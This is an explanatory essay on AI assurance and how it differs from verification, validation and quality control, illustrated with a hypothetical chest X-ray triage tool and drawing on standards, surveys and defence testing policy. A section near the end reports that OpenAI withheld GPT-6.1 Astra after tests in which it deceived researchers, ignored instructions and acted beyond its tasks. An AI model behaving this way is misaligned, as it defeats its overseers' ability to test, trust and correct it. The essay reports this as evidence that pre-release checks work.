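# AI assurance compared with verification, validation and quality control

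## What assurance, verification, validation and quality control mean

AI assurance is the work of giving people good grounds to rely on an AI system. Those people might be a hospital about to buy a diagnostic tool, or a regulator deciding whether the hospital may use it. Engineers have long done comparable work for aircraft and railway signals, and accountants for company accounts. People who work on AI assurance have borrowed terms from all of these trades, and the terms overlap and sometimes conflict. Some people treat AI assurance as a check on the finished system, others as quality control of the kind a factory runs, and others as reasoning that shapes design, development and use from the start. The choice determines when the work begins and who has to do it.

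Suppose a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day, and 10 of them show a collapsed lung. It has a tool that flags the X-rays that seem to show one, so that a radiologist looks at those first. The tool's makers work from a specification, a written statement of what the tool must do. The hospital needs to treat patients with a collapsed lung sooner. Most of the vocabulary exists to distinguish the specification from the need.

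### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, the software engineer Barry Boehm (1984) distinguished them with two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

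A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification for the invented X-ray tool requires it to agree with radiologists on at least 95% of images. A tool that never flags anything agrees with them on the 490 images without a collapsed lung, which is 98% of the day's 500. It passes verification but finds none of the ten patients the hospital bought it to find. The programmers met the specification, but the specification was wrong. Pezzè and Young (2008) point out in *Software Testing and Analysis* that specifications contain mistakes because people write them. They describe verification as comparing the products of development with one another, such as a module with its specification or the assembled system with the system specification. Validation compares those products with what users actually need. It can start before the product is finished, because users can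 review the planned behaviour early on or try a beta version later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes how these terms relate for AI in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (which US agencies shorten to TEVV). Evaluation is the broad concept. It means using a documented method to determine, by numbers or by judgement, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals, and NIST takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. It is a repeatable procedure that determines one or more measurable characteristics, such as how many inputs from a fixed dataset receive the expected response.

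On this scheme, a test result counts as verification or validation only when someone compares it with a specification or with users' needs. For example, the makers of the hypothetical tool might run it on 2,000 stored X-rays and count the collapsed lungs it flags. Comparing the count with the figure in their specification is verification. The same count can be used for validation if the stored images resemble the ones this hospital takes and its radiologists have decided how many missed cases they can accept. Much of evaluation involves no testing. NIST gives the example of an evaluator who interviews users about their needs before benchmarking the system against them.

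NIST requires an evaluator to know the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use the system for validation, but not for verification. This tends to divide the work between parties. NIST observes that a developer has deep insight into a model but seldom learns how resellers and end users employ it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. The makers of the invented tool could verify it more or less alone, but they would need the hospital's help to validate it.

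NIST's scheme for using these terms is still a proposal. It published the outline for comment and plans to hand the eventual draft to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, after which NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. NIST also acknowledges that evaluators cannot turn every requirement into a testable criterion, that TEVV results hold only for a time, and that what evaluators learn about an AI system is often a tendency or a likelihood. Assurance is still needed to decide what such results justify believing.

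### Assurance as grounds for confidence

The most exact definition of assurance comes from systems engineering. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the first part of the international standard numbered 15026, assurance is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". (ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations, and IEEE is a professional body of engineers.)

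Assurance in this definition is a state of the evidence, separate from the activities that produce it, because grounds are something a person has or lacks. The word "justified" excludes confidence that comes from good salesmanship. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a system, with limits, conditions and duration specified. A note to the definition requires a claim: "By definition, assurance is about a claim." Calling the invented X-ray tool "assured" is therefore incomplete without saying what is claimed about it. The words "will be" allow claims about the future, including claims about systems that nobody has built yet.

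Evidence is data, such as test, inspection or audit results, used to support a claim. An assurance case is an auditable document that sets out the argument from the evidence to the claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

Clause 4.2 of the standard connects all this to verification and validation. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, assurance justifies confidence in one of two things, or in both:

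- that the system, as specified, meets real-world needs and expectations
- that the system, as built and operated, meets the specification

Validation, at least when it examines the specification, gives confidence that the specification captures the need. Verification gives confidence that the system meets the specification. If both are true, the system meets the need. If either is false, that conclusion doesn't follow. In the case of the X-ray tool that never flags anything, the specification doesn't capture the need. A tool with an excellent specification but a bug in its image loader doesn't meet its specification.

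Verification and validation are sources of assurance, so a team does not have to choose between them and assurance. Assurance adds a claim and an argument. Someone has to state what the results are supposed to show and explain why a score on stored images bears on what will happen in the emergency department next winter.

In clause 4.2, ISO/IEC/IEEE hold that it is often worth paying to reduce uncertainty about a property even when the estimate of the property stays the same. This answers the objection that assurance is only verification and validation with a report added, though the objection is partly right, since writing an argument down does not improve a system. Suppose the invented tool flags 9 of the 10 collapsed lungs on its first day. The estimate of its hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. If after ten days it has flagged 90 out of 100, the estimate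 is still 90%, but the interval has narrowed to about 83% to 94%. The tool is no better, but the hospital now has grounds to rule out a hit rate of 70%, which it did not have on the first day. According to the clause, greater dependence brings a greater demand for strong grounds, so the more a hospital relies on the tool, the more it should want to reduce this uncertainty.

Clause 4.2 does not exactly match the usual definition of validation. The first half of the clause concerns the system *as specified*, whereas validation, in the wording NIST takes from ISO 9000, concerns the resulting product. A hospital that tries out the finished tool and finds it useful has evidence that both the specification and the build are sound. If the trial goes badly, however, the hospital cannot tell from the trial alone which of the two is at fault, which is a practical reason to check them separately.

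The word "valid" can also cause confusion, because ISO/IEC/IEEE use it in the logician's sense when describing arguments. They call an argument valid when the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. An argument about the invented tool could therefore be valid even though one of its premises was false and nobody had validated the tool.

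The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard does not cover the assurance of services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, or how to measure or analyse any particular property. Many AI products reach customers as ongoing services, so their makers can use the standard's vocabulary but will need other sources for much of the practice.

### Quality assurance and quality control

The quality terms come from a different tradition, which focuses on the organisation that makes a product. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), the fifth edition of ISO 9000, replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026. Its final draft, which ISO put to the vote in February, defines quality assurance as the part of quality management "focused on providing confidence that quality requirements will be fulfilled" and quality control as the part "focused on fulfilling quality requirements".

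Taken literally, this would make almost anything a manufacturer does to get the product right count as quality control. In everyday use, the term means checking outputs or products against requirements to find and stop defects. People who compare AI assurance with quality control usually have this narrower activity in mind. Quality assurance works mainly by preventing defects and usually operates within a quality management system, which is the set of documented policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage quality.

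In the invented hospital, a radiologist who re-reads a handful of the day's 500 images to catch wrong flags is doing quality control. The tool's makers are doing quality assurance when they require two radiologists to label every training image and record that both did.

Quality control can cover needs that are missing from the specification, because the ISO draft defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", which can include an expectation that nobody wrote down. In practice its scope is narrower, because an inspector with a minute per item needs a written criterion and tends to miss whatever that criterion leaves out.

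Quality assurance and assurance in the ISO/IEC/IEEE sense are easy to confuse because both are defined in terms of confidence. Quality assurance is part of an organisation's management and concerns its quality requirements as a whole, whereas assurance concerns one claim about one system. A manufacturer could follow every procedure in its handbook and still sell an X-ray tool that misses collapsed lungs on images from a ward's portable machine. Records of those procedures would be useful evidence in an argument about the tool, but they would not settle whether it works on images from that machine.

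### Competing uses of "AI assurance"

The term "assurance" is used more loosely when applied to AI. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation, and in the case of AI that something is trustworthiness. The law firm Burges Salmon explained the three verbs in its summary of the guide, *The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published an Introduction*. Measuring means gathering quantitative or qualitative data on how the system functions, evaluating means assessing its risks and impacts, and communicating means informing people inside and outside the organisation. The government kept all three verbs in its later *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, where it accepts that several kinds of actor can do the work, including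 the firms that develop AI.

The British definition does not mention a claim. Under it, an evaluator could measure and report the hypothetical X-ray tool's hit rate, errors by age group and running costs, but leave the hospital to work out whether the results justify relying on the tool overnight, when no radiologist is on duty. The definition does usefully include communication, because grounds for confidence don't help a buyer if they stay in the developer's files.

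MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, defines AI assurance differently. According to *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), MITRE uses the term for a process of "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" over the whole life cycle of a system that uses AI, so that the system works well and benefits its stakeholders. The paper traces the term to software assurance and quality assurance. Managing a risk may require changing the system, so MITRE's definition covers both making a system safe and having grounds to believe that it is safe. The first can happen without the second. If the makers of the invented tool retrained it and halved its misses, but nobody measured the improvement, the hospital would have a safer tool without any more reason to trust it.

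Ward and colleagues also provide some evidence that the field is disorganized. They reviewed about 50 documents on AI assurance and mapped 11 categories and 66 specific needs, separating concepts that some frameworks had combined and merging others that had gone by several names. They found that in many cases the frameworks' definitions contradicted one another or were missing.

Accountants use "assurance" in a more specific sense. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner examines a company's statements against set criteria and reports an opinion to the people who will rely on it. The UK government says the term originated in accountancy. The nearest equivalent for AI is an audit in the sense used by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), whose *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against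 transparent criteria. NTIA acknowledges that organisations can audit their own systems, but it uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. An auditor may check only the developer's claims, or may judge the system's trustworthiness regardless of those claims.

NTIA defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can give justified confidence that a system operates in context "in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". It treats an audit as one tool of assurance. The definition draws on both MITRE and the UK government. NTIA took the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, which had taken it from software assurance standards.

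The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition can accommodate the other usages, so they conflict less than they seem to. Measuring and evaluating produce evidence for a claim about the system. Managing risk changes the system until the claim is true. An independent opinion is further evidence, valuable because the person who gives it did not build the tool. The other usages work less well as starting points, because "an independent opinion" excludes a developer's own reasoning during design and "managing risk" leaves the grounds for confidence in the claim without a name. That is a fair reason to prefer the engineering definition. However, it is abstract and does not identify who should do the work or with what methods. The other usages do, which is partly why they are popular.

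### The terms British firms use

The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned a study of which of these words businesses use. Houghton and King (2024), in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries for the company DG Cities. They also interviewed 30 leaders who develop or deploy AI in human resources, finance, and connected and autonomous vehicles.

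For the processes that make sure AI works and that people use it as intended, the terms most in use were "AI governance" (28%), "AI quality assurance" (26%) and "AI risk management" (25%). Use of the government's own term, "AI assurance", ranged from 21% in manufacturing to 10% in financial services. A third of respondents did not know. When Houghton and King asked which term people preferred, the gap was wider:

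| Preferred term | All firms | Small and medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 30% | 24% | 34% |
| AI quality assurance | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| AI risk management | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| AI assurance | 10% | 11% | 9% |

Twice as many respondents chose "AI quality assurance" as chose "AI assurance". Respondents picked from a list of labels, and the figures do not show what they took each label to mean, so the survey cannot show whether British managers understand assurance as a branch of quality management. About 98% of respondents said they were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with performance testing, against 35% for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Risk assessment and performance testing are routine in business, so familiarity with the names is weak evidence that respondents have applied them to AI.

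Half of the respondents thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differ in meaning. Those who explained how they distinguish such terms described an audit as formal and external, as NTIA does, and an assessment as broader and vaguer than an audit or testing. They described testing as happening before release, whereas NIST's scheme does not tie it to a particular stage.

One interviewee, from a bank, found "AI assurance" too vague and preferred "AI risk management" because AI would fit into the bank's large existing risk department. Another, a developer of autonomous vehicles, saw a different problem and asked, "what are you assuring? What are you trying to show that you've achieved?" The developer was in effect asking for a claim, which the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition requires but the word "trustworthiness" leaves unspecified.

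### The conceptions side by side

The entries under timing and responsibility describe usual practice, and exceptions to most of them are easy to find.

| Conception | Question asked | Object examined | Timing | Who does it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | The products of each stage of development | During development and before release | Mostly the developer | A result for each requirement |
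| Validation | Does it meet the needs of its intended use? | The specification, then the system in its context | From the first user reviews to trials in real use | The developer together with the user | Evidence that the system suits that use, or does not |
| Quality control, in the everyday sense | Does this item meet requirements? | Single outputs or products | During production and use | Inspectors and operators | Defects caught before they do harm |
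| Quality assurance | Will the organisation meet its quality requirements? | Processes and records | Continuously | The organisation's quality staff | Confidence in the organisation's work |
| Assurance, as ISO/IEC/IEEE define it | What justifies confidence in this claim? | A claim, with its argument and evidence | Throughout the life cycle | No fixed party | Grounds for justified confidence |
| AI assurance, as the UK government defines it | How trustworthy is the system? | Data, models, systems and their operation | During development and deployment | Developers, users or outside firms | Measurements and evaluations that others can read |
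| AI assurance, as MITRE defines it in Ward and colleagues | Which risks does the system pose, and are they under control? | The system and the people and institutions around it | Throughout the life cycle | The project team with its stakeholders | Risks found and managed |
| Assurance in the accountant's sense | Does the subject meet the criteria, in an outsider's judgement? | A system, a process or statements about them | Once there is something to examine | An independent practitioner | An opinion |

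## Deciding when assurance should begin

Assurance can begin before there is anything to test, because a claim may concern a system that nobody has built yet. Whether it should begin that early is harder to settle, since there are good arguments on both sides. Early work takes up people's time on projects that may never be finished, while late work may find a fault after the money to fix it has run out. The most popular argument for starting early, that faults found late cost far more to fix, is weaker than its reputation suggests.

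### Evidence that only development can supply

Some evidence exists only while a system is in development. Suppose the makers of the invented X-ray tool want to claim that it works on patients it has never seen. They need to show that no patient has images in both the training set and the test set, since a model may do well on a patient whose other X-rays it learned from. This is easy to check while the images still carry patient numbers. If the makers delete the numbers for privacy before dividing up the images, testing the finished tool will not show whether any patient is in both sets.

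The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) discusses this kind of evidence under traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a model came to behave as it does. It warns that most machine-learning models are not traceable unless someone makes an effort to make them so. It says the testing strategy should cover where the training data came from, how the developers worked and what instruments they built into the model.

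Design choices also limit what anyone can show later. If the invented tool gives only a flag or no flag and discards the score behind it, the hospital cannot count near misses or notice falling scores. The Department of Defense says engineers often remove diagnostic instruments before a system goes into service, and suggests keeping them in AI systems despite the extra weight, power and cooling they may need. The design also needs to make room for a guard, a separate component that checks or limits the AI component while it runs.

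Gaps in early documents create extra work for testers. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist that a test lead fills in with the programme's manager before writing the test strategy. If the requirements don't define the limits of the hardware, the testers have to push it until it fails instead of testing up to those limits. If the developers have documented how to swap in a retrained model, an AI specialist reviews the document; otherwise, the testers ask for a live demonstration. Pomales and Charnetzki prepared the checklist at MITRE for the defence department's developmental test office and were still looking for partners to pilot it, so its benefits are plausible but unproven.

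The Department of Defense also argues that a model can pass its tests by luck, because test cases are few compared with the inputs it could receive. Stakeholders therefore need some assurance that the model reaches its answers for the right reasons, which is difficult to get from outside a finished product.

### Why check at the end

A final check examines the version that people will use. This matters more for AI than for most software because retraining changes a model's performance, and the Department of Defense notes that the kind and size of the change are generally unpredictable. A careful study of the hypothetical tool in March is only indirect evidence about the version the hospital installs in June. Early evidence can show that the makers labelled the images well, but the last round of training could still have stopped the tool from working.

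A late start also helps to keep assessors independent. An assessor who spends a year advising the designers will find it awkward to say that the design was a mistake, particularly if part of it was the assessor's idea. Professions that sell outside opinions have rules about this. However, an assessor who arrives at the end knows less and has to rely on the records that remain. A large organisation can avoid this problem by having one group advise during development and another judge the result, but a small one may be unable to split the roles because only one person understands the model.

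Buyers of ready-made models often cannot choose when assurance begins. A hospital that buys the invented tool cannot influence how the makers chose their images, and may not be able to find out. It can still try the tool on its own X-rays.

A final check comes too late to influence most decisions. It cannot add quality that a product lacks, as the management writer W. Edwards Deming argued about factory inspection.

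### Whether late faults cost more

Barry Boehm, whose two questions distinguish verification from validation, is the main source for the belief that faults become much more expensive to fix over time. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he charted the relative cost of fixing errors at successive phases of a project. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports that one of his charts shows the cost of fixing a requirements error rising 40-fold between requirements work and acceptance testing. Another shows costs on large projects rising 100-fold before delivery, with a flatter curve for small projects.

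The data behind these curves came from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, when programmers still used punched cards. Menzies and colleagues could not reanalyse them because nobody had published the data points, and they could not tell whether "cost" meant effort or money in two of the four sources. Nearly every later citation they followed led back to Boehm. One NASA report listed nine studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

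Independent evidence is mixed on how much harder defects are to fix late in a project. At workshops on software defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects a defect cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, but they gave no raw data. At NASA's Johnson centre, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

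Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and logging work in which developers time their tasks and record the phase in which each defect entered the product and the phase in which they removed it. To get the time per defect, the researchers divided the time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with there. They then compared defects of the same origin that teams had removed at different phases. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant at the 99% level and not trivially small. The median times, in minutes per defect, were as follows:

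| Origin of the defect | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Only one difference in the study passed both tests, and it is not in the table. Defects from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a factor of three, which is far below 40 or 100.

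The study provides stronger evidence against a 40-fold rise in fixing time than against a doubling, because fixing times varied so much that a moderate increase could go undetected. Requirements defects, the category most relevant to a wrong specification, showed the steepest increase. At the 90th percentile, they took 42 minutes to fix in the first review and 126 minutes in system testing.

The projects were also unusual. The median team had six people and worked for two months. The Team Software Process comes from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the researchers. It requires teams to review their work early, and these teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began. The study included no teams that skipped early checks, so it can't show what happens to them. It also covers nothing after delivery and ignores how serious each defect was. Menzies and colleagues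 accept that the effect may persist in very large systems or in software that needs high assurance.

Neither body of evidence was about machine learning, and one ratio probably could not cover it. The effort a late fix takes depends on how much work someone has to redo. In the invented X-ray tool, changing the score at which it raises a flag might take an afternoon at any stage. If the makers discover just before release that they trained it on no images from portable machines, they may need months to collect and label some. Menzies and colleagues' figures look plausible for the flagging score, and Boehm's curve looks plausible for the missing images.

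Whether an early review saves time overall depends heavily on how much longer faults take to fix late. Suppose reviewing the invented tool's training data early takes 10 working days and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would take 5 days to fix then. If the same fault takes *k* times as long to fix late, the review saves an average of 0.2 × (5*k* − 5) = *k* − 1 days of fixing. That is 39 days at Boehm's ratio of 40, but only 1.5 days at the ratio of 2.5 that requirements defects reached in integration testing. The review saves more time than it takes only if *k* is above 11.

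This leaves out harm to patients from faults that nobody finds before release, which could easily outweigh the developers' time. But a thorough check at the end might catch those faults too, so possible harm is a reason to check well but not, by itself, to check early. The loss of evidence is a better reason to start early, and it holds whatever the ratio is.

### Two pilots of outside assurance

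Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, looked at timing in two real AI projects. They designed a procedure for assessors from outside the team to carry out, ideally after each stage of a project. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, about every stage from the choice of problem to monitoring in use. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades both the process and its results on a four-level scale and recommends improvements.

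The first pilot examined a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already shut down without ever deploying. Kim and colleagues interviewed four people who had worked on it. One blamed pressure from the business to show it was doing something in AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The developers had not properly consulted the intended users at the start, and the tool was poorly received in testing. A few conversations with those users before coding began could have exposed the problem.

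The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end users. One user could not get the concrete information they wanted about the tool's effects on people who need housing. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one interviewee struggled to remember stages that had ended long before. The document project had also lost knowledge through staff changes, so both cases illustrate the loss-of-evidence argument.

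Kim and colleagues also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinion of the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it sound and expected it to be usable. One welcomed its attention to the stage when a project is only an idea. Another, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Two wanted the assessors to form a lasting partnership with the developers. This might make the advice more useful, but it would make it harder for the assessors to stay independent, which is the reason for hiring outsiders.

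Kim and colleagues therefore conclude that assurance is best done at every stage but "might be *most* valuable when conducted early" if resources are short. The "might" is necessary because both pilots looked back at work already done, and nobody compared an early assessment with a late one. In hindsight, someone should have asked the users of the tagging tool what they wanted, but executives who wanted to be seen doing AI might not have listened to the answer.

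Two projects can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often, or how often an early assessor would prevent it. Kim and colleagues tested their own procedure and did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so half of what the procedure should assess went largely untested. They found their experts through professional contacts and referrals. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their evidence exploratory.

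### The US defence department's change of approach

The US military has much longer experience with this question. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the Air Force traditionally tested aircraft in two phases that did not overlap. Developmental testing checked that the aircraft met its technical specification and the contract. Operational testing then evaluated it independently, with typical personnel using it in conditions close to combat. An aircraft that failed the second phase went back to the first.

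The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that this sequence fails for AI. Deployed models will certainly meet conditions that were missing from their training data, so developers have to keep retraining them and testing each new version. The report advised the Air Force to test AI throughout its life cycle and found that the Air Force was mostly improvising its AI tests.

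The defence department's guidebook of February 2025 turns that advice into a procedure. The department wants to move away from what it calls an "event-based, serial approach". Testers join while others are still writing the requirements, and check that each requirement can be tested, both in principle and with a workable test programme. They also assess whether suitable training and test data exist. Since testing every operating condition is impractical, they identify the parts of the design that matter most and are most likely to perform poorly in the field, and test those first. They report what they learn to the designers and to the people planning how troops will use the system.

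Measurement continues after the system enters service because the model will change. The evidence goes into an assurance package, the department's name for a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The system still goes through a final operational test, but the test should reveal fewer unexpected problems.

The guidebook only offers advice on early testing, however. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes formal policy for this kind of testing as "not yet available" and warns that wider testing may raise costs and lengthen schedules. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set formal rules for operational testing of AI, the later phase, since December 2024.

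The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar gap for weapons in general. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2025) compared the department's binding policies with the practices of leading companies. The policies for the two acquisition routes that take most of the money largely left out involving testers early and testing repeatedly. GAO made 13 recommendations, all of which were still open as of March 2026. The department planned to revise its main testing policies by the end of 2026.

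Meanwhile, its leaders have been pushing for speed. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself, ordered officials to get the newest commercial AI models to its users within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department still wants constant feedback, but from operators who are already using the system. It has little chance to influence the development of a model bought under the 30-day rule, and little time to check it before use.

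The independent office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a watchdog's finding that, after staff cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". In August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public test reports. The Pentagon expected the cuts to the office to save money, while critics expected expensive mistakes. Both articles concern weapons in general, but a shortage of testers would be at least as serious a problem for an AI system that needs repeated testing.

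### A model that failed its last check

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company's alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In those tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

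This is good evidence that a check before release can stop a product, even when the company has strong commercial reasons to release it. The testers examined the model that customers would have used, and the company had a standard the model could fail. A record of careful development would have been a poor substitute, because nobody can tell from a description of the training data that a model will try to mislead its testers.

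The check was expensive because OpenAI had already paid to train the model by the time of the decision. The company had planned to launch it in October, and Gangwar reported that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Tests on earlier versions might have revealed the problem sooner, but the public accounts don't show whether they would have, and some behaviour may appear only once a model is capable enough. The testers worked for OpenAI, so their negative verdict, which went against the company's interest, is easier for outsiders to trust than a pass would have been.

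### Choosing by system

A workable rule is to start assurance with the earliest decision the organisation can still change and finish by checking the exact version people will use. The starting point therefore depends on whether the organisation builds, adapts or buys the system.

If the hypothetical hospital builds its own X-ray tool, assurance should begin when someone first proposes the tool. Before anyone trains a model, radiologists can say whether they would use it, and the project team can decide at the same meeting which records to keep. These steps are cheap, so they should come first when money is short. The hospital should also keep at least one competent person out of the design work to test the final version. It should not drop that test to save money, because a patient can die if a collapsed lung is missed.

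If the hospital trains an existing model further on its own images, it can't change how the original model was developed, but it can still change what it adds. It should test the model before adapting it. Otherwise, when the adapted tool misses a collapsed lung, nobody will know whether the fault was in the original model or came from the adaptation. The hospital is acting as a developer when it supplies its own images and labels, so it should keep the records a developer would keep for them.

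If the hospital is buying a finished tool, the earliest decision still open is whether to buy one, and which. The hospital should write down what it needs before it sees a demonstration, and ask the seller for records of the training data and tests. Then it should try the tool on its own X-rays, with its own staff, before relying on it. If the seller will not share its records, the hospital has to depend mostly on that trial, and should claim no more than the trial supports. For example, a good result on the main department's machines does not justify relying on the tool for images from the ward's portable machine.

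## Stating the claim and designing the system to support it

A hospital that wants to claim no more than its evidence supports has to write the claim down exactly. "The tool is safe" is too vague, because no test result could prove it false. Whenever the tool missed a collapsed lung, its makers could say that no tool is perfect. An exact claim also lets the designers work out which parts of the system have to work for the claim to hold, and what should happen when one fails.

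### The parts of a claim

Besides a property, limits on its value, a duration and conditions, a claim as ISO/IEC/IEEE define it limits the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits. For the invented X-ray tool, a claim with all these parts would be:

> For twelve months, the tool misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs among adult emergency patients at three named hospitals, shown with 95% confidence.

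| Part | In the X-ray claim | What the makers could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The share of collapsed lungs that the tool misses | Report agreement with radiologists, which is high even for a tool that flags nothing |
| Limit on its value | At most 5% | Call any miss rate a success |
| Allowed uncertainty | Shown with 95% confidence | Rely on 20 cases and good luck |
| Duration | Twelve months | Quote the same results in five years' time |
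| Conditions | Adult emergency patients at three named hospitals | Sell the tool to a children's hospital |

Evidence can refute a claim this specific. If the tool flagged 90 of the first 100 collapsed lungs, as in the earlier example, its miss rate would probably be between 6% and 17%, and the hospital would have to reject the claim.

The 5% and the 95% are separate figures, and it is a coincidence that they add up to 100. The 95% describes how strict the test is. If the tool missed more than 5% of collapsed lungs, it would pass the test at most one time in 20. Working out how many X-rays the test needs is part of verification. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which X-rays the testers drew. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that the duration and the conditions can add further uncertainties. Testing more of last year's X-rays cannot establish that next year's patients will be similar.

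The wording still leaves some things open, including what counts as a collapsed lung. A CT scan can reveal small collapses that radiologists cannot see on an X-ray, so the tool's measured miss rate will be higher if it is judged against CT scans. Suppose the makers and the hospitals decide to judge it against the reading that two radiologists agree on.

The claim also pools the three hospitals. Suppose two of them each see ten collapsed lungs a day and the third sees two. If the tool misses 3% at the large hospitals and 20% at the small one, it misses 4.5% overall and the claim is true. The overall rate doesn't show how the tool performs at the small hospital, which should ask for a claim of its own.

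The biggest gap in the claim is that a tool could satisfy it by flagging every X-ray, since it would then miss nothing. The hospitals therefore need a second claim about false alarms, for example that the tool flags at most 10% of X-rays without a collapsed lung. At the hospital described earlier, which takes 490 such X-rays a day, that would still allow 49 false alarms a day.

Some frameworks start from a much broader claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the US Department of Defense: within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Nobody can test this claim directly, because it doesn't specify the outcomes or the risks. But it obliges a team to look for every serious risk, whereas the X-ray claim concerns only one. Measurable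 claims can support the broad one, provided that someone has searched for the risks.

### From hazards to claims

This search is called hazard analysis. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. ISO/IEC/IEEE use the related idea of a dangerous condition, a system state that leads to harm when combined with certain states of the surroundings. For example, an unflagged collapsed lung is dangerous when the queue is long. The hospital can therefore reduce the risk by improving the tool or shortening the queue.

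The English National Health Service explains how to look for hazards in its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. One technique it lists, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, takes each piece of information that flows through a system and applies five guidewords to it. For the X-ray tool's flag, the results might be as follows:

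| Guideword | What could happen | What has to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A collapsed lung gets no flag | The AI model |
| Commission | A healthy lung gets a flag, and other patients wait longer | The AI model |
| Late | The flag arrives after the patient has gone home | The hospital's network and computers |
| Early | The tool reports before the second view of the chest has arrived | The software that sends it images |
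| Incorrect | The flag appears on another patient's record | The records software |

Only two of these five hazards depend mainly on the model, so even a perfect model would leave the other three in place. The health service wants clinicians involved because engineers alone are unlikely to find all the hazards. It also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. A radiologist may come to treat an unflagged X-ray as cleared by the tool, although its makers never claimed that it clears X-rays.

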